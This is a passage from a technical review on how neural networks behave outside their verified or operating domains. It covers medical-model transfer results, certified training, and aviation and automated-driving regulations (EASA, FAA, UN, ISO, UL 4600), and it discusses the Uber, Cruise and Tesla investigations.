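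The right alarm threshold, however, still varied widely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100, and Emory Healthcare at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. The first version is a logistic regression and the second a set of decision trees, so the problem is not limited to neural networks.

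Studies of other diseases show how poorly the phrase "a new hospital" predicts the loss. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* compares results on a model's original data with results elsewhere:

| What the model examined | New data | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | another hospital | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| Brain waves | other universities | 92.5% | 90.2% |
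| Brain waves | another university | 99.4% | 95.3% |
| Movement or handwriting | a language left out of training | about 82% | about 38% to 65% |

Average performance can stay high on new data even when results vary widely between studies. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* found that models detected, on average, 92% of lupus cases in studies that used only their own data and 90% in studies that used independent data. But the expected range for the next independent study was 32% to 99%. For a hospital about to install such a model, that range matters more than the two-point difference between the averages.

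*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep-learning models in which most performed worse on outside data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, all six models performed worse on outside data, often because they raised more false alarms. One of them, a fracture detector trained on younger patients, raised many more false alarms on older ones.

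*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 40 of 213 studies tested models on independent data, and most of those 40 used another public data set instead of data from patients at a new hospital.

### Whether distance predicts the loss

If a network's performance fell steadily with distance from its training data, an operator could measure that distance to estimate how far to trust the network. *Control+Shift* (2024) found that accuracy on generated variants of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, fell mostly linearly with the distance from the new pictures to their nearest neighbours in the training data. The slope varied between networks and was gentler for those trained on artificially altered pictures.

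*On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) found the opposite for one network and corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. It measured distance by comparing the overall statistics of the network's internal values. Two corrupted test sets had almost equal distances, 223.36 and 224.04, but the network classified 61.06% of one correctly and 46.99% of the other.

The fog experiments suggest why distance can mislead. Panwar and colleagues tried to remove light fog from pictures before detection. A trained network's pictures were much closer, pixel by pixel, to the clear originals than those from a simple 2009 method, yet the detector scored 0.609 on the network's pictures and 0.627 on the older method's. The older method's pictures were further from the originals than the foggy pictures were, but they had strong contrast, which probably helps a detector find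 vehicles. Ghalan and colleagues had the reverse problem. A mathematical formula imitated the simulator's fog fairly well, but their steering network reacted far more strongly to the imitation. The distance that matters is how far an input has moved in the features the network uses, which a general measure of distance doesn't show.

Distance from the training data is still useful as a warning. In *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, Roschewitz (2023) used classifiers' confidence to estimate their accuracy on new data, but did not trust that confidence for images too far from the training data. Over 13 tasks, this reduced estimation error by a median of 27% compared with the best earlier method.

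Published drops in performance may also be larger than typical ones. *WILDS* (2020), a widely used collection of data sets with real changes in conditions, deliberately included only those with large drops. It left out others in which performance hardly changed under the new conditions.

### Whether a certificate inside helps outside

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. To do so, researchers would take several networks built for the same driving, flying or medical task, prove a property of some of them over the same domain, and compare how all of them behave at increasing distances outside that domain.

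Proving something about a finished network doesn't change it. But developers often train networks to be easier to verify, and this *certified training* could affect behaviour outside the verified domain. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) come closest to testing this in *CTBENCH*. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits so that a verifier could prove the answer stays the same under small pixel changes, then tested them on 15 other kinds of corruption, such as stripes and changes in brightness.

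Certified training greatly improved performance on some corruptions but seriously worsened it on others, including changes in brightness, which is worrying for any system used outdoors. The networks with the most proved answers did not reliably perform best under corruption, so a developer can't use the number of proofs to predict performance outside the verified domain.

Mao and colleagues measured how much of its normal accuracy each network kept under corruption, which favors networks that start out less accurate. On CIFAR-10, their standard network was right 91% of the time and their most accurate certified network 79%. If the certified network kept 90% of its accuracy under a given corruption and the standard one kept only 80%, the standard network would still be right more often, 73% of the time against 71%.

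A certificate computed afresh in new conditions can also be weaker. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, studied *randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise to a picture many times and returns the most common answer. That answer provably stays the same for any change to the picture smaller than

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

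where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a radius of 0.32. If fog makes the network less consistent and the probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, the radius shrinks to 0.13. Sun and colleagues found that the average radius fell by up to about 55% under changes like fog, frost and low contrast, counting wrong answers as zero. It held up much better under fine-grained noise, which resembles the noise used in training.

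Results from statistical guarantees suggest that a margin helps outside the checked conditions. *CARE* (2026) limits the rate at which AI-written medical summaries leave out important information. The guarantee doesn't cover data from a different source, but the error rate stayed within its 15% limit in 19 of 20 such transfers and reached 15.5% in the other. The error rate had been well below the limit on the original data, so it could rise without exceeding it. The braking network's extra metre beyond its box also came from such a margin.

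A margin can be too small once conditions change, and a larger one can make the system less useful. *Available Guardrails* (2026) certifies systems that answer only when they are sufficiently confident. When requests the system was not built for rose to 30% of the total, only about 75% of its answers were correct. Correcting for the new mix raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026), a narrow certified range contained the true value in only 30% of cases once conditions had changed more than in training. A range about ten times as wide still worked, but only because of its width.

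Protection that depends on a proof can stop abruptly when the proof's assumptions no longer hold. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves which actions keep a car from colliding with others on a motorway, and uses the result to build a shield that blocks a neural network's unsafe choices. The proof assumes that no car exceeds a set top speed. The shield checks the network's choices only while the surroundings behave as the proof assumes, so if another car drives faster, the network's choices go through unfiltered.

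## Aviation rules when operation leaves the approved domain

An aviation approval, like a theorem, holds under stated conditions. A regulator certifies an aircraft type for certain ranges of speed, altitude, weight and weather. The flight manual lists the limits, and the crew must stay within them. Onboard equipment must work as intended throughout those ranges. If the equipment includes a neural network, the developer needs evidence that the network does so, or a plan for the conditions that the evidence doesn't cover.

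The usual evidence for flight software does not suit neural networks. Developers normally trace the code back to requirements and show that their tests exercise all of it. Cofer points out that a network's layers and weights don't correspond to particular requirements, and that full test coverage of a network is too easy to achieve. In the braking network, two tests with readings of 3 and 25 metres exercise each ReLU both on and off, but neither reveals that the car accelerates towards an obstacle 1 metre away.

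EASA therefore proposes *learning assurance*, a series of checks on the data, the training and the finished network. Its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024) sets these out as numbered objectives. Level 1 systems assist a person, who makes every decision and takes every action. Level 2 systems can act by themselves while a person supervises and can override them at any time.

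### Law, guidance and drafts

Existing aviation law applies to an aircraft with a neural network on board, but the objectives written specifically for machine learning are not yet law. EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA can still refer to these objectives in the documents that set the terms of a particular company's certification project.

EASA then published draft rules on 10 November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The consultation was to last three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In September 2026, EASA (2026) listed its recent work in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific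 aviation authorities. The list included the first proposal but not the second.

EASA (2026) is also revising the concept paper. Proposed Issue 03, published in June with comments due by 12 August, adds networks that learn by trial and error, and systems that operate with remote human supervision or no supervision.

The objectives state what a developer has to show but mostly leave open how. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) therefore proposes processes for meeting them. The standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are also writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983 (AS6983 in earlier drafts). In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described it as forthcoming. In Cofer's 2023 outline, the developer defines the ODD, collects data to match it, trains and verifies the network, then shows that the version on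 the aircraft's computer keeps the verified properties.

### The system's domain and the network's domain

EASA describes operating conditions at two levels. The *operational domain* (OD) sets out the conditions for the whole system, including the weather and places in which it will operate. The *operational design domain* (ODD) sets out the conditions for the learned component in more detail. It includes conditions that matter only to the network, such as the camera's brightness and contrast, or blur from vibration.

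The ODD determines which data the developer collects for training and testing, and which inputs a monitor accepts in service, so an omission affects all three. If nobody thinks of volcanic ash on the lens, the training and test pictures contain no ash, and the monitor has no limit for it. EASA's main safeguard against such omissions is a review by experts in both the aircraft system and the learned component. A monitor that flags unfamiliar pictures might also detect the ash, with the error rates described earlier.

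The network's domain can be narrower than the system's. Suppose a landing system may operate when visibility is at least 800 metres, but the ODD of its camera network requires at least 3,000 metres. At 2,000 metres, the aircraft is within its approved conditions, but the evidence about the network doesn't apply. The developer knows in advance that the aircraft will leave the network's ODD, so the design needs another source of guidance for those cases, such as radio navigation or the crew.

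EASA also allows a few ranges in the ODD to be wider than those of the whole system if this improves the network's performance. The *LARD 2.0* detector that missed many runways just outside its approach cone shows why this is useful.

### The evidence required before approval

Several of EASA's objectives concern the trained network:

| Objective | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| LM-04 | Limit how much worse the network can perform in service than in development |
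| LM-10 | Test the network against its requirements |
| LM-11 | Analyse how small changes in the training data or process affect the result |
| LM-12 | Check that small input disturbances, such as sensor noise, don't upset the output anywhere in the ODD |
| LM-13 | Check the network in adverse conditions |
| LM-14 | Use the test data to check the limit from LM-04 |

LM-04 calls for a *generalisation bound*. Let G be the difference between the network's error rate on its training data and its error rate in service. The developer chooses a tolerance ε and a small probability δ, and shows that

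Pr(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where the probability is over the data sets the developer might have collected. One classical bound is

G < √[(d log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples and d, the *VC dimension*, measures how complicated a pattern this type of network can fit. Suppose d is one million and the developer has 100 million pictures. With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.23, so a network with a 2% error rate in training could have a 25% error rate in service. To reduce the bound to 0.01, the developer would need about 124 billion pictures.

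EASA acknowledges this problem, citing the first CoDANN report (2020), which it wrote with Daedalean. Until better bounds are available, it suggests using a large separate test set, which gives a bound that doesn't depend on the network's complexity. Pai's figure of 26,393 images for detecting No Entry signs agrees with a standard bound of this kind.

Both types of bound assume that inputs in service come from the same distribution as the data. A proof covers every input in its domain, however often each occurs, but a generalisation bound covers an average, so it can fail even if every input stays inside the ODD. Suppose the ODD includes day and dusk, and a network misses 1% of runways by day and 10% at dusk. If 5% of its test pictures show dusk and the rest show day, its average miss rate in testing is 1.45%. On a route where half the landings are at dusk, the average rises to 5.5%.

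The developer also has to show that the tests cover the ODD. Objective LM-16 requires performance results that cover every pair of ODD parameters. With twenty parameters of ten values each, there are 19,000 pairs of values, and a single test can cover 190 of them. Covering every pair is therefore manageable, while testing all 10²⁰ full combinations is not. But a network could pass tests on low sun with a wet runway, low sun with haze, and haze with a wet runway, and still fail when all three occur together. Objective DM-08 separately requires test data that cover the whole ODD with the "necessary level" of completeness, so the developer and EASA have to agree on how much is enough.

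LM-13 is the objective that comes closest to addressing how a network behaves outside its domain. It calls for tests in difficult conditions inside the ODD, such as snow and fog, on out-of-distribution inputs, and on inputs chosen to make the network fail. A developer therefore can't ignore behaviour outside the ODD. EASA doesn't set a general pass mark for these tests, so developers define acceptable levels of robustness for their own use. Good results on selected inputs from outside the ODD don't extend it.

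### ForMuLA and the credit for a proof

In a joint project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), EASA and Collins Aerospace tested how proofs could support these objectives. They published the results in April 2023, and EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises them.

The network estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing in an aircraft, or how much longer it will last. Its input is a series of recent *condition indicators*, numbers that reflect the state of the bearing. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. A wrong estimate could lead them to replace a bearing too early or too late, but it wouldn't directly steer an aircraft.

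Cofer lists three types of property that the project verified: stability, robustness and monotonicity. Stability can be written as

if |x − x₀| ≤ δ, then |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ ε

where x₀ is a recorded input, x is a slightly different one, and f is the network's estimate. Here δ limits the change in the input and ε the change in the estimate. Monotonicity concerns the direction of change. For example, when an indicator shows steadily increasing damage over the recorded period, the estimate should not go up.

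The developers would like such properties to hold for every possible input. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023), Kirov, Rollini and colleagues instead verified them in regions around points in the test data set. They first calculated bounds on the output, then ran simulations to look for counterexamples. They left for future work the question of how closely the local results approximate the global property.

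Regions around test points can cover very little of the possible input space. Suppose a network has 20 inputs and each region spans 10% of the range of each input. Each region then contains 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, of the space, and a thousand regions contain at most 10⁻¹⁷. Most of the remaining inputs probably describe histories that no bearing would have, but the proofs don't show which of them a real bearing will produce next.

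The network is also a benchmark in the verification competition. Ladner and colleagues describe three versions of it and three types of property, two of which apply only near a given point. A verifier can settle every benchmark problem and still leave most of the ODD without a proof.

EASA concluded from the project that some formal methods are an efficient way to meet certain certification objectives. The concept paper gives formal methods more limited credit. For robustness, EASA calls them promising but notes that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". It suggests using verifiers to find inputs that make the network fail, which developers can then add to the training data. This use is sensible, but it gives developers no credit for a proof.

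A proof may be more useful when developers move the network to the aircraft's computer. They often convert the network to another format or store its weights less precisely, and EASA expects that they will need specific methods, such as formal ones, to show that the verified properties still hold. This addresses the earlier premise that the network in the vehicle computes the same function as the network in the proof, but not the premises about weather or sensors.

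ForMuLA therefore did not show that a proof can replace the other evidence. According to the EASA summary, the tools also need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs.

### Which networks EASA will accept

The amount of evidence depends on what could happen if the equipment fails. Aviation uses development assurance levels, from A for equipment whose failure could be catastrophic down to D for minor effects (a further level, E, covers failures with no effect on safety). A higher level requires stricter development and checking. For large aeroplanes, regulators also limit how often each type of failure may occur:

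| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest average rate per flight hour | Does EASA initially accept a network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | no |
| B | hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | no |
| C | major | 10⁻⁵ | yes, if trained on labelled examples |
| D | minor | may exceed 10⁻⁵ | yes |

The last column comes from Issue 02. In it, EASA explains that it has little operating experience with these methods and that some ways to show compliance at the highest levels don't exist yet. Similar limits apply to air traffic control. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 lists the new kinds of system that the new issue covers but doesn't mention any change to these limits.

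EASA adds that developers should not lower the assurance level of anything inside a machine-learning component. In conventional design, they can sometimes lower it when an independent part of the system guards against errors. Run-time assurance similarly relies on a trusted monitor and backup to make up for an untrusted controller. Read literally, EASA's rule means that a network in a level A function stays at level A even with a monitor and backup, so EASA wouldn't initially accept the network.

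Cofer, by contrast, thinks simple networks could support functions up to level A. He counts a network as simple if its inputs are a small number of well-defined sensor values, each with a minimum and a maximum, which excludes images. The developer would still need to complete the full learning-assurance process and argue convincingly that the network does nothing unintended, for example from a proof or extremely dense testing. For level D, Cofer suggests treating the network as a black box and testing it against its requirements.

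His proposal makes better use of verification than EASA's limit does. A computer can check every grid point of a Safety Net for collision avoidance but not every picture a landing camera might take, and EASA's limit treats the two alike. EASA's caution is still reasonable for a first set of rules. The Safety Net's fixed speeds showed that even a complete check of a simple network can leave out a variable that determines whether aircraft collide. A proof can justify level A only if someone has reviewed the list of variables as carefully as the network.

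### The FAA's approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also treats machine learning as an addition to the existing approval system. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates networks that stay fixed in service from those that keep learning, and the agency plans to gain experience with lower-risk uses first. EASA's Issue 02 covers only fixed networks, and EASA won't accept one that keeps learning.

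The FAA has also sponsored work on a less detailed alternative to long lists of objectives. In a report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply *Overarching Properties* to a system that helps an aircraft line up with a runway. There are three such properties:

- *Intent* means that the specified behaviour is what people actually need.
- *Correctness* means that the system behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
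- *Innocuity* means that anything in the system beyond what the specification requires does no unacceptable harm.

This research does not change FAA policy, but it offers a useful way to think about the verified domain. A developer could make a proof easier by leaving snow out of the verified domain. Snow at a northern airport would still be foreseeable, so correctness would require either some evidence about it or a restriction that keeps the system from operating there in winter.

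Innocuity raises a harder problem. In conventional software, engineers can identify code that no requirement calls for and examine or remove it. A network has no separate part for unfamiliar inputs, because it uses the same weights for every input. A proof about the verified domain can't establish that the network's outputs outside it are harmless, as the two versions of the braking network showed.

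EASA's list gives a developer more specific instructions than the Overarching Properties, which leave more room to choose a suitable argument. Both depend on someone foreseeing the conditions in which the system will operate.

### When a premise fails in flight

EASA expects the system to help detect an exit from the ODD. Under EXP-05, the system must be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD in range and distribution. EXP-06 requires the same kind of monitoring for the component's performance. EXP-04 and EXP-07 require the system to estimate its confidence in each output and check that the confidence is high enough.

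Checking whether an input is within range can take a fraction of a second, but checking a distribution takes many inputs. A monitor can reject a single picture for being too dark, but it needs data from many landings to detect that an airline now lands at dusk ten times as often as the developer assumed. A classifier's confidence also needs to be tested as a warning signal for the particular task, because it performed poorly in the medical comparison by Gutbrod and colleagues.

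These objectives refer to the ODD, which may be much larger than the verified domain. An aircraft can fly in approved weather, with every input in its permitted range, while the network receives an image that no proof covers, and an ODD monitor would correctly raise no alert. Developers who rely on a proof for safety therefore also need either a check that inputs fall within the verified domain or other evidence for the rest of the ODD.

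When a monitor reports an exit from the ODD, the crew has to act. EXP-18 calls for training and instructions that include procedures for responding to the ODD and confidence monitors. EXP-19 calls for giving the crew information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to correct them. At Levels 1 and 2, responsibility stays with people much as it does today, even if the system was controlling the aircraft at the time.

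Pilots on a landing approach already have a good fallback, which they practise regularly. They can stop the descent, climb away and try again. But an aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second (136 knots) covers the last 700 metres in ten seconds, and the alarm, the pilot's decision and the aircraft's response have to fit into that time. If the monitor fails to detect that the system has left its approved domain, the pilots will start the procedure only if they notice the problem themselves. EASA warns that it is not enough to place a person "in the loop", and asks whether the role is realistic in abnormal conditions. If nobody supervises the system, the developer has to build the response into the aircraft or its ground systems.

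### What happens to the approval afterwards

A single exit from the ODD doesn't normally end an approval. If the monitor reports the exit and the crew takes over safely, the system has worked as designed and the approval still applies under its stated conditions. An undetected exit is more serious because it casts doubt on the monitor as well as the network.

Investigators need records to tell these cases apart. Under EXP-08 and EXP-09, EASA expects developers to provide a way to record the monitors' results and enough other data to reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs. The airline uses the data to check that its operations are safe. The company that holds the approval looks for unexpected behaviour and for *drift*, a gradual change in the inputs away from the original assumptions. Accident investigators use the data to reconstruct events, so an airborne system also needs a memory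 unit that survives a crash.

If the records show that an assumption was wrong, the company can restrict the conditions of use, improve the monitor or retrain the network. EASA treats a retrained network as a change to the approved product. The company has to assess which earlier evidence still applies and confirm again that the data and checks are complete. It also has to rerun the verifier, because the original proof covers only the old weights.

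The regulator acts when the problem makes the aircraft unsafe and is likely to affect others of the same type. It can issue an *airworthiness directive*, a legal order that requires every operator of that type to take a stated action. If a landing system misreads wet runways at dusk, the directive could ban its use in those conditions until the company has an approved fix.

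## Driving rules when a vehicle leaves its operating domain

An automated car can leave its operational design domain (ODD) during an ordinary trip, for example when it starts to rain or roadworks cover the lane markings. Road rules therefore regulate what the vehicle does next. It has to detect that it has left the ODD, then either hand control to a driver or bring itself to a *minimal risk condition*, usually a controlled stop in the safest place it can reach.

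*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* explains why the stop matters. A developer can keep a safety case manageable by limiting it to the ODD, but this works only if the vehicle has ways to stay inside it. A safety case for dry roads gives little assurance about a car that keeps driving in the rain. The paper also argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions. For example, a car with one blocked camera may still be able to reach a lay-by, while one that has lost all its cameras may have to stop in its lane.

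### Who has to deal with the exit

The rules differ mainly in how much they leave to a person:

| Arrangement | What happens when a premise fails |
|---|---|
| Driver assistance | The driver has to notice and take over, even without a warning. |
| Automated driving with a driver on standby | The system asks the driver to take over, keeps driving in the meantime, and stops if nobody responds. |
| Driverless operation | The system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. |

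Under the UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, drivers "always remain responsible" for control of the vehicle and must constantly watch the road and the system. This rule assigns responsibility, but it doesn't make drivers react faster. If glare blinds the camera and no alarm sounds, safety depends on whether the driver is already paying attention.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, covers motorway driving at up to 130 km/h with a driver on standby. Except after a severe failure, the system must give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a request to take over before it starts to stop the car. At top speed, the car travels about 360 metres in that time, in the conditions that triggered the request. Giving this much notice before the car leaves its operational design domain (ODD) is easy when the ODD ends at a motorway exit marked on a map, but much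 harder in sudden fog. A developer who relies on a proof needs the verified domain to extend well past the conditions that trigger the request.

### A network that judges the driver

A handover also depends on the driver being able to take over in time. A neural network could estimate this from measurements of the driver, but that network would need checking too. Grese and Pasareanu describe how to verify a network that classifies a driver's likely reaction time as slow, medium or fast. Their work is part of SafeSCAD, a University of York project on control shared between car and driver.

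They use a verifier in several ways. *Local robustness* is how much a recorded input can change without changing the network's answer. *Targeted robustness* rules out only one wrong answer, so it can hold over a larger region. In their example, the verifier proves that the network will not label a fast driver as slow. The same method can also rule out the opposite mistake, which is more dangerous because a car that takes a slow driver for a fast one will ask for help too late.

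A *sensitivity* check changes one measurement at a time and can test increases and decreases separately. If a small increase changes the network's answer but a decrease must be large to change it, the network may be biased.

These checks cover small regions around single drivers. Grese and Pasareanu verify larger regions around groups of similar recordings, but these still leave gaps. Suppose the network receives two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how much of the last minute the driver spent watching the road and one for how steadily the driver held the wheel. The verifier has proved that the network answers "fast" for every input within 0.15 of (0.8, 0.7) and "slow" for every input within 0.2 of (0.2, 0.3). A driver at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.36 from both centres. The network still returns an answer, perhaps "fast", but neither proof covers it.

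A car designed to be cautious would treat any driver in a gap as slow and ask for help earlier. This is sensible if few drivers fall into the gaps, but if most do, the car will treat nearly everyone as slow and the network will serve little purpose.

Even inside a verified region, the proof covers only the network's output, not how quickly the driver reacts. Someone who has taken a sedating allergy tablet may produce the same measurements as an alert driver, in which case the network outputs "fast", as proved, even though the driver reacts too late.

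### Hazards without a fault

Car makers have long followed ISO 26262, a standard on hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a short circuit or a software bug. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that occur when everything works as designed. It calls the weakness behind such a hazard a *functional insufficiency* and the circumstances that expose it a *triggering condition*. It also covers misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee.

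Suppose the braking car approaches a parked lorry carrying long poles that stick out six metres behind it. The distance sensor is mounted low and correctly measures the distance to the lorry's bumper. Every reading is between 5 and 20 metres, and the network brakes fully. The car stops 5.5 metres from the bumper, so it hits the poles even though no part has failed and the theorem holds throughout.

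ISO 21448 divides scenarios according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, for example by improving the sensor or restricting where the car may drive. The developer also has to look for unknown hazardous scenarios and argue that the risk from those still undiscovered is acceptably low.

Suppose a test fleet has recorded 200 hazardous encounters and sorted them into types, 20 of which occurred only once. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed puts the chance that the next hazardous encounter will be of a new type at about 20/200, or 10%. The estimate assumes that future driving resembles the test drives, so it doesn't apply if the company expands to a snowier city.

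A formal proof helps mainly with known scenarios. A verifier can search a whole range of distances, speeds and heights of the sun for crashes, as in the emergency-braking benchmark. It can find combinations that a test driver would never have tried, but it won't find the overhanging poles unless someone has included such loads in the model.

The publicly available specification ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts this approach to machine learning. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the learned component and its data, analyse what could make the component's output unsafe, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep checking the component in service. Under this approach, a training set with no examples of wet roads at night is a safety problem even if the code has no bugs.

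### Keeping the safety case up to date

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is written for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe particular tests or technologies. The case has to cover exits from the operational design domain, including unexpected ones. If a developer limits the car to good weather, for example, the developer also has to explain how the car detects that the weather is good and what it does if the weather changes while it is crossing a bridge.

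The standard's safety indicators tie the claims in the safety case to measurements on the road. Suppose a developer claims that the car fails to detect that it has left its ODD at most once per 100,000 kilometres. Staff could check recorded trips for undetected departures. If they find five in that distance, they have a defeater for the claim and need to revise the safety case or the car.

Under UN recommendations collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, an on-board recorder would log the time of every exit from the operational design domain and every fallback response. But a recorder can log only the exits that the car detects, so finding the missed ones requires independent information, such as weather records or camera footage.

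ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 allow formal proofs as evidence but do not require them. The older ISO 26262 recommends formal verification for software units at its two highest safety levels, but it recommends code inspection more strongly.

### The UN regulation

In June 2026, the United Nations' forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a treaty that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

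Despite the vote, Regulation No. 185 is still a draft in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, it counts as adopted and enters into force the same day. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, summarises the draft global text. The draft requires manufacturers to describe the operational design domain (ODD), including its geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. They must also have processes to monitor the system in service, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to reassess hazards.

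For evidence of safety, the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the drafting group's Japanese co-chair in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer could reasonably put a formal proof in the safety case, with an argument that its premises hold on the road. Its usefulness there depends largely on whether the approval authority has staff who can judge that argument. Guidance on the evidence manufacturers should supply went to the forum's November session, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

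GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026) records a proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The weaker wording is more accurate, because a car stopped in a motorway lane may have reduced its risk without making it as small as possible.

### The EU, the UK and the United States

In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding rules for approving automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must set measurable limits for the operational design domain (ODD). The system must recognise those limits, anticipate an exit where it can, and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches a limit. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) adds guidance for the Commission on defining the ODD and testing for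 approval. A 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex adds separate requirements for cars that park themselves.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving car may have a *user-in-charge*, who is generally not liable for how the car drives itself but must take over when the car alerts them to do so. The car must give them enough time and deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. Much of the detail depends on further regulations, and the government has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

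The United States has no comparable approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, most of which deal with equipment such as brakes and lights. No federal standard tests what an automated system does at the edge of its ODD. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, has studied how 81 of those standards could apply to automated vehicles. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft global regulation, including how it might relate to future US rules. For now, the agency's main power is to investigate vehicles already on the road and, if it finds a safety defect, to seek a recall.

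### Three investigations

In each case below, the designers made assumptions about the road, the driver or the fallback. These assumptions were not premises of a formal proof, but they failed in the same ways such premises can.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, examined the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 110 metres ahead and the car was moving at about 44 miles per hour (19.7 metres per second). Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car would have stopped in 32 metres, and three seconds after detecting her it still had about 51 metres.

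The car didn't use this time because the software was not designed to handle pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement needed to predict her path. When it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The design relied on the operator to step in, but she was looking at her phone.

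The premises that pedestrians use crossings and that the operator watches the road had both failed. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies that test automated vehicles on public roads. It also asked Arizona to require those companies to submit an application explaining how they will manage the risks.

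In San Francisco in October 2023, the fallback caused harm. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked but also hit her. The taxi stopped, misidentified the collision as an impact to its side, and then tried to pull over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over was based on the premise that after a minor crash, a car is safer at the roadside than in its lane. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision. Monitoring in service also depends on what companies choose to report, and Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty because its early reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging.

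NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving concerns a monitor that may fail to warn the driver. Teslarati reported that the regulator had already asked in 2016 how the car determines whether its camera input is "compromised or degraded", after a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a white lorry trailer against a bright sky. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced its current monitor as part of that change.

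The present case rests on the premises that the cameras can see the road and that the driver gets a warning in time when they can't. NHTSA wrote to Tesla on 2 July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*) that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they were expected to intervene. The letter is about visibility problems that the car cannot clear for itself, such as glare, fog and dust. It may not cover ordinary rain and darkness, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

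For each such condition, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise it after it comes into view, how long the system takes to alert the driver, and how long passes between the alert and the handover. In the letter, NHTSA also requests the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. An engineer would need much the same figures to set the boundary of an ODD.

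Another question for Tesla is which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all. It's the right question, but Tesla can list only the conditions it knows about, so its answer cannot include the unknown hazardous scenarios described in ISO 21448.

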